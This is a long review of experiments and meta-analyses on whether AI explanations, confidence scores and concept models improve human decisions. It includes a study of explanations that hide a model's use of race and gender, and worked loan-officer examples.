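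Confidence scores are not always this useful. The model's raw scores were a poor guide to its accuracy, and the researchers corrected them with separate data before showing them to anyone. In an experiment by Fügener and colleagues on recognising dog breeds, included in the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, people scored 80% with the AI's advice whether or not they also saw its certainty. An explanation might help more where the score helps less, but the comparison by Bansal and colleagues can't show this because everyone who saw advice also saw the score.

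### Right advice and wrong advice

Nearly equal averages can hide changes in behaviour. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, people who saw the top answer explained did better than the confidence group when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. They deferred to the AI more, like the officers with explanation A in the loan example. Bansal and colleagues had seen the same pattern in a pilot with 50 people per condition. There, explaining both answers weakened the effect, presumably because the second colour made people consider the alternative. One review opened with praise and ended with criticism, and a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped reading there.

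If an AI is right 84% of the time, people who accept 10 points more of its wrong advice can keep the same overall score by following only 2 points more of its right advice. The 88% and 89% in the table are therefore not reassuring for a bank that employs officers to catch errors.

The book review results do not fit this account, because explaining the top answer improved people's performance by 5% on the reviews the AI got wrong. The researchers point out that people working alone got most of those reviews right. Participants saw the AI fail on easy cases and may have learned to rely on it less. In their comments, 30% of participants who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. But this can't fully explain the improvement, because people who saw only the confidence score met the same obvious mistakes.

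The results may simply depend on the particular errors. All participants in a task saw the same cases in the same order, so the findings on wrong advice come from eight beer reviews, eight book reviews and seven LSAT questions. The researchers tested the differences in overall accuracy but report no such tests for right and wrong advice separately. The rise in deference is therefore less certain than the lack of any gain in accuracy.

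Adaptive explanations changed behaviour roughly as intended. When the AI was unsure, people who saw them agreed with it less often than people who saw only the top answer explained. Their decisions were not noticeably better, probably because the AI was usually right even when it was less confident. In the less confident half, it was right on 18 reviews and wrong on 7, so a reader who became more suspicious of all its advice had more right advice to reject than wrong. Suspicion helps only if people doubt the AI when it is wrong and then find the correct answer themselves.

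### Short explanations written by people

LIME often highlights several scattered phrases, and participants in the pilot had complained that some explanations made no intuitive sense. Bansal and colleagues added the hand-made explanations to find out how much higher quality would help. For each review, one of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for "positive" and another for "negative". For the LSAT, a researcher condensed each explanation from a preparation book to at most two sentences and wrote arguments of similar length and tone for the wrong answers.

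These explanations did not help either, even when they were short and made sense. On the reviews, participants were about as accurate with adaptive explanations from a researcher as with those from LIME (p = 0.19 for beers and 0.43 for books). On the LSAT, they scored 70% with the best version and 69.5% with the confidence score alone.

More participants said the AI's assistance was useful when they saw the hand-made adaptive explanations than when they saw only the confidence score: 70% against 57% for the beer reviews, 65% against 49% for the book reviews, and 63% against 45% for the LSAT. A bank that chose between the two by surveying its officers would have picked the explanations, although they barely changed the number of correct decisions.

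The experiment is weaker evidence against focused explanations in general. The researcher selected the phrases that made the best case for each answer, so when the AI was confident and wrong, the explanation was a short, persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Nobody selected phrases because readers tended to overlook them or because they would expose an error. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations should inform people rather than convince them.

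The researchers analysed comments from roughly 330 people who had seen explanations. Of these, 29 said they had used the explanations to skim the text faster, and only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. A reader can easily start at a highlighted phrase and read no further. Employers may value the time saved, but the experiment measured only accuracy.

### Rules for two tables of facts

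An officer's loan file looks more like a table than a review. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used tables of facts about people and a naturally short kind of explanation called an anchor. An anchor is a rule that names a few features that settle the AI's output, whatever the values of the others. In the loan example, missed payments and debt bring the estimated risk to 57%. Together they are an anchor for refusal if job tenure and savings can never lower the risk by more than seven points. Neither is enough alone, and removing either one reverses the decision.

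The researchers divided 300 people between two tasks. In one, participants read up to 12 facts about a person, such as education and occupation, and judged whether that person had a high income. In the other, participants predicted whether a defendant would commit another offence within two years. On each task, some worked alone, some saw the AI's advice and some saw the advice with an anchor. Nobody saw a confidence score. Everyone decided 50 cases and, as in the review experiment, learned after each one whether they had been right.

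On the income task, the AI was right 84% of the time. According to the figures in the meta-analysis, people scored 64% alone, 70% with advice and 73% with advice and an anchor. The extra three points were not significant (p = 0.28), but with 50 people per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. The true effect of the anchors could be anything from a one-point loss to a seven-point gain.

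On the reoffending task, where the AI was right only 69% of the time, Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant difference between any of the groups, including between people who got the AI's advice and people who worked alone. Those who worked alone scored about 64%, so they had little to gain from the AI.

Unlike in the review experiment, the researchers found no sign that explanations increased deference. Participants followed correct advice more often than wrong advice, and the anchors had no significant effect on how often they followed either. Participants may not have paid much attention to the anchors. Those shown an anchor did not take meaningfully longer to decide than those shown only the advice, and only 16 of the 200 people who had advice said they had mainly relied on the AI.

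### The meals experiment

The clearest gain over advice alone came from the meals experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, where explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 74%. There are several reasons not to expect a similar gain from feature-importance bars.

The explanations were ingredient lists and photographs of similar meals rather than feature weights. A list of ingredients informs someone who can't tell what is on a plate, whereas a loan officer who sees a bar for debt can already find the debt in the file. The participants also needed the help, since they did slightly worse than chance on their own.

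The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Only 19 people saw the advice without an explanation, while 65 saw it with one. The researchers tested the difference by treating all 2,016 answers from these 84 people as independent, and obtained p = 0.02. This overstates the evidence, because answers from one person tend to be alike. When Schemmer and colleagues compared people's average scores instead, the interval around the gain just included zero. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same main results, which makes it less likely that the gain was due to luck.

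The paper also does not show whether explanations helped people reject more wrong advice or accept more right advice. It reports separate accuracies for right and wrong advice for the two kinds of explanation, but not for people who saw advice alone. The AI was right 75% of the time, so participants could have reached 74% accuracy by following almost all of its advice, but they still rejected about half of the wrong advice.

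### How a gain can arise without better judgment

On the income task, people given advice with anchors scored nine points more than people working alone, but people given only the advice scored six points more. Alufaisan and colleagues remark that without the advice-only group, they could have wrongly concluded that explanations improve decisions. Some experiments have no such group. In *"Why is 'Chicago' Deceptive?"* (2020), Lai, Liu and Tan tested three forms of assistance for spotting fake hotel reviews, and all three combined advice with highlighted words. The highlights may have contributed nothing to the improvement over people working alone.

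Even the right comparison group cannot prevent a misleading gain if the AI is much more accurate than the people. Let p be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of people alone. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, don't matter here. Among the rest, the cases where only the AI is right exceed those where only the person is right by exactly p − h, as a share of all cases. Now suppose an explanation makes people give way to the AI in an extra share d of their disagreements, regardless of who is right. Then

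change in team accuracy = d × (p − h)

The table applies this to the experiments described so far and to Lai and Tan's earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews. The figures for Lai and Tan's experiment come from Bansal and colleagues. The table assumes that an explanation makes people defer to the AI in 20% more of their disagreements with it, without improving their judgment.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Change in team accuracy |
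|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | +7.2 points |
| Fat content of meals | 46% | 75% | +5.8 points |
| Income | 64% | 84% | +4.0 points |
| LSAT questions | 58% | 65% | +1.4 points |
| Reoffending | 64% | 69% | +1.0 points |
| Beer reviews | 82% | 84% | +0.4 points |
| Book reviews | 87.5% | 84% | −0.7 points |

The same change in behaviour appears to improve decisions about hotel reviews but make no difference to those about beer reviews. It would account for nearly all of the six-point gain on the meals, though this does not show that it caused the gain.

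Lai and Tan's participants were 51.1% accurate alone and 74.6% accurate with the AI's help, but they would have reached the AI's own 87.0% by following all its advice. Bansal and colleagues list eight earlier studies in which explanations improved people's performance, on tasks from predicting loan defaults to estimating house prices. In every one, the AI alone did better than the person with the AI. In such a setting, an explanation that persuades people to stop thinking and follow the AI improves accuracy, which is the usual measure. A bank that cares only about accuracy should therefore remove its loan officer, but if it keeps the officer to catch the AI's errors, judging explanations by accuracy can favor those that discourage the officer from looking for errors.

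A bank can make this calculation before it runs a trial. If its loan officers are right on 75% of applications and its model is right on 80%, having the officers defer to the model in an additional 20% of disagreements would raise their accuracy by only one percentage point. An explanation that raised accuracy by four points would therefore deserve attention, because deference alone would be unlikely to produce a gain that large.

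### The pooled results

To combine experiments with different tasks, meta-analyses divide each difference in average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores, which gives a standardised mean difference. If that standard deviation is 10 percentage points, as is typical of the experiments above, a standardised difference of 0.1 corresponds to one percentage point.

Schemmer and colleagues found nine articles that met their criteria. People who saw AI advice with explanations did better than people working alone, by 0.59 standard deviations. Compared with people who saw only the advice, the difference was 0.07, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.30. On the scale above, that difference is less than one percentage point, and the interval runs from a small loss to a gain of three points.

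The estimate of 0.07 comes from 11 comparisons with 999 observations, none of them from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, and everyone who received advice in the Bansal experiment also saw a confidence score. By their definition, the experiment had no group with unexplained advice, so it could not be included.

Four of the 11 comparisons tested feature-importance explanations, and none showed a meaningful benefit. In one, nine people used feature importance to predict incomes and scored 65.5%, against 70% with advice alone. The other three come from an experiment by Carton and colleagues on spotting abusive online comments, in which the amount of highlighting made no visible difference. Accuracy was 51.8% with single words highlighted, 52.6% with the most abusive passage highlighted and 52.4% with all the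 abusive passages highlighted, against 52.5% with no highlights. The largest gains in the pool came from other kinds of explanation, mainly rules and similar cases in small experiments. The largest, 1.36, came from a group of 15 people choosing insulin doses.

The figure at the other extreme is also doubtful. The meta-analysis reports that anchors clearly lowered accuracy on the reoffending task, from 63.9% to 60.0%, but Alufaisan and colleagues, who ran the original study, found no difference (p > 0.75). Schemmer and colleagues had to reconstruct many standard deviations from published intervals, so the individual entries are less precise than the decimal places imply.

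Another of their findings would matter to a bank if it held up. People who had AI help with explanations did better than people alone by 0.72 when the cases were texts, but by only 0.01 when they were tables. However, seven of the eight comparisons that used tables were about whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, which neither people nor AI predict well. The eighth, which was about incomes, showed a gain of 0.78. The difference between texts and tables is therefore probably due more to what was being predicted than to the format of the data.

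A later meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), covers three times as many articles and gives nearly the same estimate with more precision. Across its 27 articles, explanations added 0.09 to the effect of advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), which is statistically significant but still amounts to about one percentage point. Unlike the earlier meta-analysis, it counts advice with a confidence score as advice without an explanation, so its baseline mixes advice with and without confidence scores.

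Haag also rated how vulnerable each study was to bias, for example because its authors did not describe how they assigned people to groups or had excluded many participants afterwards. The gain shrank as the quality of the studies rose:

| Risk of bias | Gain from explanations over advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Low | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

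The best studies therefore suggest a gain of about half a percentage point, or none. Across studies of all qualities, the estimate was 0.11 for feature-importance explanations, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to be different for the advice to change. The differences between the three kinds were well within what chance could produce.

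In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. The loss was 0.25 when people saw explanations and 0.21 when they didn't, a difference that was not significant. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either.

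They suggest that researchers should put less effort into explanations and confidence scores, which goes further than their evidence. They compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have differed from those without in their tasks, participants and AIs. The two averages are each uncertain by about 0.2, so the comparison could easily miss a benefit of the size Haag found. Their result makes a large general benefit unlikely but is little evidence for or against a small one.

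The combination's performance did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same design on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI achieved by itself. One possible reason is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. If so, the same explanation could be more useful to an experienced loan officer than to a crowd worker, and most of these experiments tested crowd workers.

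The averages also combine explanations that people can check with ones they must take on trust. A reader can't check a rule about a defendant's age, but can see that a list of ingredients is wrong if it includes bacon and the photograph shows beetroot. Haag found no kind of explanation that was reliably better than the others and suspects that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the kind. Too few studies report the information needed to measure that fit, so the data can't be used to test this.

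The three meta-analyses pooled measures of overall performance, not of overreliance. The gain of about one percentage point that Haag found could therefore come from people catching more of the AI's errors, as with explanation B in the loan example, or deferring to it more, as with explanation A.

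## Showing the factors that people consider relevant

Most of the explanations described so far showed the factors with the most weight in the model. Lai and colleagues instead emphasised the words that people consider relevant. In one comparison, this helped people reject the AI's wrong advice without rejecting more of its correct advice. The gain did not appear in comparisons where everyone judged the same 20 film reviews.

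### From ten reviews to a filter

The participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The researchers trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make enough mistakes to study, and it classified 85.2% of a test set correctly. For each review, LIME picked the ten words that most influenced the AI's output. The interface highlighted these words in blue if they counted towards "positive" and in red if they counted towards "negative", with darker shades for larger weights.

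The researchers then built a filter for relevance in three steps:

1. People read ten sample reviews. Some typed in the words they considered important for judging the review. Others saw the AI's highlighted words and marked whether they agreed that each one was important.
2. A simple model learned from these answers to predict which other words the same person would consider relevant. It worked from numerical descriptions in which words with similar meanings look alike, so someone who chose "superb" would probably also get "excellent". For examples of irrelevant words, the researchers used random words that the person had not chosen. They did not rely on the "disagree" answers, because people tended to reject any word that pointed against the review's overall verdict.
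3. In new reviews, LIME picked ten words as before, and the interface greyed out those that the filter classed as irrelevant.

The filter can only remove emphasis, so a telling word that LIME misses stays unhighlighted, however relevant people consider it.

People who typed their own words gave 11 different ones on average, while people who marked the AI's words approved 52. The ten words that people typed most often were all positive, such as "masterpiece" and "enjoyable", and the filters based on typed words often greyed out "best" and "like". Even the filters based on the AI's words often greyed out "not", "no" and "bad", which are important in a negative review. A bank that wants to know which factors its loan officers consider relevant should probably show them a list instead of a blank box, and then check what the filter greys out.

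### Random reviews and fixed reviews

In Study 1, 118 people judged the same 20 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw all ten highlights, and two groups saw explanations filtered by words they had typed or marked themselves. The filters had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or overreliance (p = 0.06), and the group that typed words tended to do worst on both. People with filters rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better. They also found the work more mentally demanding, probably because they had ten extra reviews to read.

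Study 2 removed this extra work. The researchers trained a single filter on the majority opinion of the people who had marked words in Study 1, and used it for 161 new participants. Two groups judged reviews drawn at random for each person, one with all the highlights and one with the filter. Half of the advice was again wrong. The random-review groups got these results:

| | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
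|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Reliance | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Wrong advice followed | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Right advice followed | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Because half of the advice was wrong, reliance in the last row is the average of the two shares above it. The filter worked like explanation B in the loan example. People followed much less of the wrong advice and slightly more of the right advice, and neither greater deference nor general suspicion could produce both changes.

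The other two groups judged the 20 reviews from Study 1. The filter made no significant difference to their accuracy or reliance, and the trend was slightly negative. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the two reviews on which people's mistakes had clustered. The clustering is a good reason to distrust the result, but it does not explain why the filters failed to help. In Study 1, the filters reduced errors on those two reviews and increased them on others, so leaving those two out would have made the filters look worse. More likely, the effect varies from review to review, and ten pieces of wrong advice are too few to average out the variation.

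The researchers also suggest that the filter could expose errors by fading words that have nothing to do with sentiment. The AI often goes wrong by giving weight to such words, so the remaining colours are a better guide to the right answer. In one positive review, the AI had counted "this" and "to" as negative. The filters trained on marked words greyed them out, while those trained on typed words left them in red. Among the random reviews that the AI got wrong, the filter raised the share of highlighted words supporting the right answer from 35.9% to 43.5%. When the AI was right, the share hardly changed (77.7% to 79.2%). But the colours shifted in a similar way in the fixed reviews, where decisions did not improve, so better colours alone are not enough to improve decisions.

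The estimated gain with random reviews is also imprecise because each group had only about 40 people. If the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2, the true fall in overreliance could be anywhere from 2 to 24 points.

The study had no group with randomly greyed words, so the benefit may have come from having fewer coloured words to look at. It also had no group that received advice without an explanation. If highlighting "this" and "to" misleads people, the filter may only have undone harm caused by the full explanation. A bank that shows its officers a confidence score but no bars can't tell from this experiment whether adding filtered bars would help.

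### The gain with a more accurate AI

Few organisations would use an AI that is wrong half the time. Putting the shares of right and wrong advice followed into the accuracy formula gives the results to expect from a better one:

| AI accuracy | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 74.6% | 81.8% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | 86.0% | 89.8% | 3.8 points |
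| 85.2%, as on the test set | 88.0% | 91.2% | 3.2 points |
| 95% | 91.7% | 93.8% | 2.1 points |

The filter helps at every level of AI accuracy, but it helps less as the AI improves because there are fewer errors to catch. When the AI is 95% accurate, people do worse than the AI alone, even with the filter. They catch 68.5% of its errors, which raises accuracy by 3.4 points, but they also reject 4.9% of its correct advice, which lowers it by 4.7. People would do better to follow all the advice once the AI is more than about 90% accurate if they don't have the filter, or 93% if they do.

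These figures assume that people's behavior doesn't change as the AI improves. If people check the advice less when errors are rare, they might accept more than 31.5% of the wrong advice. The table would then overstate how well people do with a good AI, though the difference between the two displays could shrink or grow.

### Building the AI from recognisable factors

Another way to show people relevant factors is to build the AI around them. A concept bottleneck model first detects a few named features, called concepts, and then calculates its advice from those alone. For example, it might check an email for time pressure and requests to open an attachment, and use the results to classify the email as fraudulent or not. Some versions let the user correct a concept and see whether the advice changes.

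Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested two such models, each with six concepts. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged which of two sparrow species each photograph showed, using concepts such as a white throat or a striped chest. Each person judged ten cases, without feedback or confidence scores. The AI was right on eight of the ten.

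| Team accuracy | No AI | Advice only | Advice with concepts | Advice with editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Neither form of concept explanation was significantly better on average than advice alone. But when the AI was wrong about an email, people followed its advice 32% of the time with fixed concepts, compared with 45% with advice only (p = 0.047). This drop in overreliance was almost the same as with the filtered film reviews. People still followed about 87% of the right advice. Overall accuracy improved little because only two of the ten pieces of advice were wrong.

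People with fixed concepts did about as well on these emails as people who had no AI. The concepts seem to have protected them from bad advice without making them better at recognising fraud. With editable concepts, the improvement over advice alone was smaller and not significant.

In the sparrow experiment, when the AI was wrong, people with fixed concepts did no better than people with advice only. When it was right, they scored 90%, compared with 85% for people with advice only, a difference that could be due to chance.

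Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use them. The results on wrong advice don't fit this conclusion well. Fixed concepts clearly reduced overreliance only in the email task, even though people felt more confident about the emails and the email concepts were harder to identify. Two of the researchers agreed on 74% of the email concepts, compared with 90% for the birds. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which conditions matter.

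The evidence that editing the concepts helps is also weak. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises the sparrow group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for advice only (p = 0.049), but people who choose to edit are probably more careful anyway. The researchers reply that the same exclusion did not bring a comparable improvement for emails, though it did raise the estimate there by a smaller amount. A designer who adds clickable boxes should expect the result for everyone who gets them, including those who ignore them.

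Two earlier experiments had less power to detect a benefit. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to tell melanomas from harmless growths in ten photographs, seven of which the AI classified correctly. The clinicians were 78.3% accurate, and their rate of agreement with the AI implies that they followed roughly 90% of its correct advice and half of its incorrect advice. All of them saw concepts, so the experiment cannot show whether concepts helped.

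The clinicians could also change the concepts with sliders. They agreed with the AI's original advice in 65.6% of the cases where they did so and 81.8% of the others. The researchers saw the lower figure as a sign of better-judged trust because it was close to the AI's accuracy of 70%. But similar rates do not show that the clinicians agreed in the right cases. They may have used the sliders when they already doubted the advice. Those who used them were hardly more accurate than those who did not (78.6% against 78.0%).

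In the other experiment, 104 lay people played Blackjack with an AI that read the cards from a picture and suggested a move. The concepts described the cards, including the player's total. Without sliders, showing concepts raised people's accuracy from 84.6% to 91.0% with an AI that was 98.9% accurate in testing, and from 78.1% to 81.4% with one that was 81.3% accurate (one-sided p = 0.042 for the two together). People also agreed with the AI more often when they saw concepts, by 4.7 and 3.5 percentage points. People playing alone chose the best move 74% of the time, so following either AI more often would improve their play. The groups, of 13 people each, were too small to establish whether their judgment also improved.

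When people used the sliders to correct the concepts, the AI's description of the case usually became more accurate, but its advice mostly did not. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 changes altered the advice. Furby and colleagues suspect that people and the AI give the concepts different weights, so a factor that an expert considers important enough to correct may have little effect on the AI's advice.

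### Whether the filter hides the evidence of an error

An explanation that shows only the factors people consider relevant could hide the ones that would expose a faulty model. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested what happens when an explanation leaves such factors out. The researchers asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

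The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three sets of rules to explain the model, each of which matched the model's output in at least 97% of cases. They showed 41 of the students either the model or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to use it.

| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
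|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these four | 70% |
| An explanation with the two wanted facts, but not race or gender | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the differences are very large. Leaving out race and gender was enough to persuade most students. The explanations could still match the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. In the extreme case, where two features always have the same value, an explanation that mentions only one can perfectly predict a model that uses only the other.

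This is a harsher test than the film-review study. The most trusted explanation included facts that the model ignored, whereas Lai and colleagues emphasised only words that LIME had found influential and left the others visible in grey. The students also judged a whole model rather than deciding about individual defendants. The film-review study shows that a relevance filter can help people catch errors in single cases, at least when they can find the right answer themselves. A reader who doubts the highlights can read the review, but a loan officer can't look up whether an applicant will default and so depends more on clues about how the model works.

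Suppose the bank's model has picked up an accidental pattern in the branch where people apply. It refuses an applicant with an estimated risk of 58%, made up of the average of 30 points, plus 10 for missed payments, 6 for debt and 14 for the branch, minus 2 for savings. Without the branch, the risk would be 44% and the bank would grant the loan. Officers consider the branch irrelevant, so a relevance filter greys it out. The two remaining reasons for refusal, missed payments and debt, are the same as in a sound decision. If the display removes the branch altogether, an officer cannot see that the refusal depended on it. A line reading "other factors: +14 points" would keep the display short and still give the officer a reason to ask what those factors were.

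A concept bottleneck model avoids part of this problem because its advice depends only on the concepts. But the label on a concept may not match what the model detects. In a test on 1,000 emails, the model used by Bogani and colleagues found only 7% of the requests to open an attachment, although its final advice was right more than 90% of the time. People can notice such mistakes by comparing the concepts with the case. In both experiments, participants changed wrongly detected concepts much more often than correct ones.

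A short list of concepts can also leave out the best evidence. A suspicious sender's address is a strong sign of fraud, but it was not one of the six concepts, so Bogani and colleagues removed the addresses from the emails to stop people from ignoring the concepts. In a real inbox the address would be there, and the experiment can't show whether six coloured boxes would draw attention away from it.

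Letting people ask for the hidden factors may be a partial remedy. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the six remaining law students a tool for exploring explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one student trusted the model. Six people are too few to measure the effect, and a loan officer with many files to review may never open such a tool.

Lai and colleagues suggest that for someone auditing a model for bias, the relevant features are the protected ones, such as race and gender. The law students wanted the model to leave these features out. A bank that filters explanations by its officers' opinions would therefore need a different display for the people who audit the model.

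## Showing the information that the decision-maker lacks

Filtering an explanation by people's own opinions tends to emphasise factors they would have considered anyway. Loan officers who always check for missed payments, for example, learn little from seeing them highlighted. Human-complementary information is information that would improve people's decisions but is missing from their own judgments, such as a debt that officers routinely overlook. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues re-analysed two earlier experiments to measure how much of this information the explanations contained. The explanations of the beer and book reviews contained almost none, so they had little chance of improving decisions.

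### Measuring what people lack

The method relies on an imaginary ideal reader, who knows how often each piece of information goes with each outcome and always makes the best decision that the information allows. Let R(V) be the average payoff this reader gets after seeing information V, and let D be the decisions people made on the same cases without an explanation. The human-complementary value of V is

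R(D and V) − R(D)

Any information people use must show up in their decisions. So if the ideal reader does as well with those decisions alone as with the decisions and V together, V adds nothing.

In a simplified loan example, half of all applicants have missed payments and, independently, half have high debt. The risk of default is 10% for applicants with neither problem, 70% for those with one and 90% for those with both. Loan officers ignore debt and refuse everyone with missed payments.

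| What the ideal reader sees | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| Officers' decisions | 70% |
| Officers' decisions and missed payments | 70% |
| Officers' decisions and debt | 80% |

The two factors predict default equally well, so SHAP would give them equal weight on average. But debt has a complementary value of 10 points and missed payments have none.

This measure detects information that people neglect, but not information that they misunderstand. Suppose the officers took missed payments as a good sign and refused everyone without them. The ideal reader would reverse their decisions, get 70% right and again gain nothing from seeing the missed payments. The officers would still need to learn what missed payments mean.

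Guo and colleagues introduced the measure ILIV-SHAP and applied it to data from 5,524 people who had judged whether videos were genuine or fake. Knowing whether a face flickered would have added more to people's judgments than to the AI's predictions, so the flicker is a good candidate for an explanation. People's own judgments captured about 15% of the available information, and the AI's predictions captured about 65%. With the AI's help, people's judgments captured only about 30%, so they left much of the information in the AI's predictions unused.

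### Fake reviews and sentiment

*Explanations are a Means to an End* also re-analyzes Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. People's unaided decisions captured at most about a fifth of the useful information in the text. Explanations that highlighted words or showed similar reviews contained between 26% and 39% of the information people lacked. For the beer and book reviews, the figure was about zero for every kind of explanation except highlights for the AI's top answer on book reviews. Guo and colleagues point out that a designer could learn this before a full trial by asking a small group to decide some cases without explanations.

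The effects on people's accuracy seem to fit. Explanations changed it by between −2 and +1 points on the beer and book reviews, and raised it much more on the hotel reviews:

| Explanation of hotel reviews | Gain in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Words that mattered to the AI | 10 points | 7 to 13 |
| Similar reviews | 8 points | 4 to 11 |
| Words picked at random | 7 points | 3 to 10 |

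The last row is a problem for this account because highlighting random words helped almost as much as highlighting the right ones, even though it gives the reader no information about which parts of a review matter. Deference could explain this, since deferring to the AI in an extra 20% of disagreements would by itself raise accuracy on this task by 7 points. The gains are therefore weak evidence that people used the information in the explanations.

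An explanation with low complementary value may still help, because it can direct people to information elsewhere in the case. Guo and colleagues give the example of using chest X-rays to decide whether to do a biopsy. The X-rays contained a lot of information that the radiologists' reports did not reflect, but explanations that used LIME, SHAP or similar cases contained little of it, so a doctor would still have to find it in the image. Similarly, a bar for debt may be useful mainly because it makes the officer open the debt record.

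### How ILIV-SHAP scores a feature

ILIV-SHAP is an attempt to build this idea into the explanation of a single case. It starts from the formula behind SHAP. Let m be the number of features, and let g(S) be the average prediction for cases that match this one on the features in the set S. SHAP gives feature i the contribution

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ g(S with i) − g(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction from adding feature i to S.

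ILIV-SHAP keeps the weights but replaces the prediction g(S) with its value, U(S). To calculate U(S), take the cases for which the AI makes the same full prediction as it does here. Suppose the ideal reader knows people's decisions on them and believes that the AI predicted g(S). U(S) is the average payoff this reader gets, minus the payoff from people's decisions alone. The score for feature i is then

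φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ U(S with i) − U(S) ]

A feature scores highly if it moves the prediction towards a figure that would improve on people's own decisions, whereas SHAP would give it a large contribution for moving the prediction in any direction.

For example, suppose the average house costs $200,000 and the AI predicts $160,000 for this one, subtracting $30,000 for a poor finish and $10,000 for age. The payoff rises as the squared error falls, and the AI's prediction is right on average for houses like this. With prices in thousands of dollars, if the ideal reader accepts the prediction, the avoidable squared error is 1,600 with neither feature, 100 with the finish alone, 900 with the age alone and 0 with both. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, the finish removes (1,500 + 900) ÷ 2 = 1,200 of the error and the age removes (700 + 100) ÷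 2 = 400.

The finish gets three-quarters of the credit, as in SHAP, and would get the same share even if everyone had already noticed it. People's decisions affect how ILIV-SHAP divides the credit only if the ideal reader can learn something from them that is not in the AI's prediction. The method divides up the value of the whole prediction without testing what each feature adds to what people already know. To test that, a designer can calculate R(D and V) − R(D) for one feature at a time, as in the loan example, although the result is an average over all cases.

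### The house-price experiment

Guo and colleagues tested ILIV-SHAP in an experiment whose hypotheses and main analysis they had preregistered. They recruited 421 people online, who each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features. The participants then saw an AI's prediction for each house and revised their estimates. They earned more the closer their estimates were to the true prices.

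To make sure that people lacked some information, the researchers labelled the year of remodelling "Feature X" and the rating of the materials and finish "Feature Y", and rescaled the values of both. One AI used all six features, while the other used only the four that people could understand, so its predictions gave them less new information. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

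Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw a table of all six features with their SHAP contributions in dollars. A third group saw the same table with highlights on the features that ILIV-SHAP scored above a threshold. That score depended on more than the size of a feature's contribution. On one screen, Feature Y was at the top of the list although it had lowered the prediction by only $6,200, less than half as much as the lack of a fireplace.

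The table below shows how far people's average error fell, in percentage points, between the first and second estimates.

| | Prediction only | With SHAP | With SHAP and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that used all six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| AI that used four features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the more complementary AI, the highlights improved people's estimates by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) or no explanation (p = 0.010). SHAP alone made no difference, as in most of the experiments on feature importance. But with the other AI, the highlights made estimates worse by about the same amount. Averaged over both AIs, the error fell by 6.0 to 6.2 points in all three conditions. The highlights may have done harm by drawing attention to features that people had already taken into account, such as the year of construction, and leading people to count those features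 twice.

The experiment also does not show that a more complementary AI is more useful in general. Across all conditions, the difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance (p = 0.555), and without highlights the less complementary AI did slightly better.

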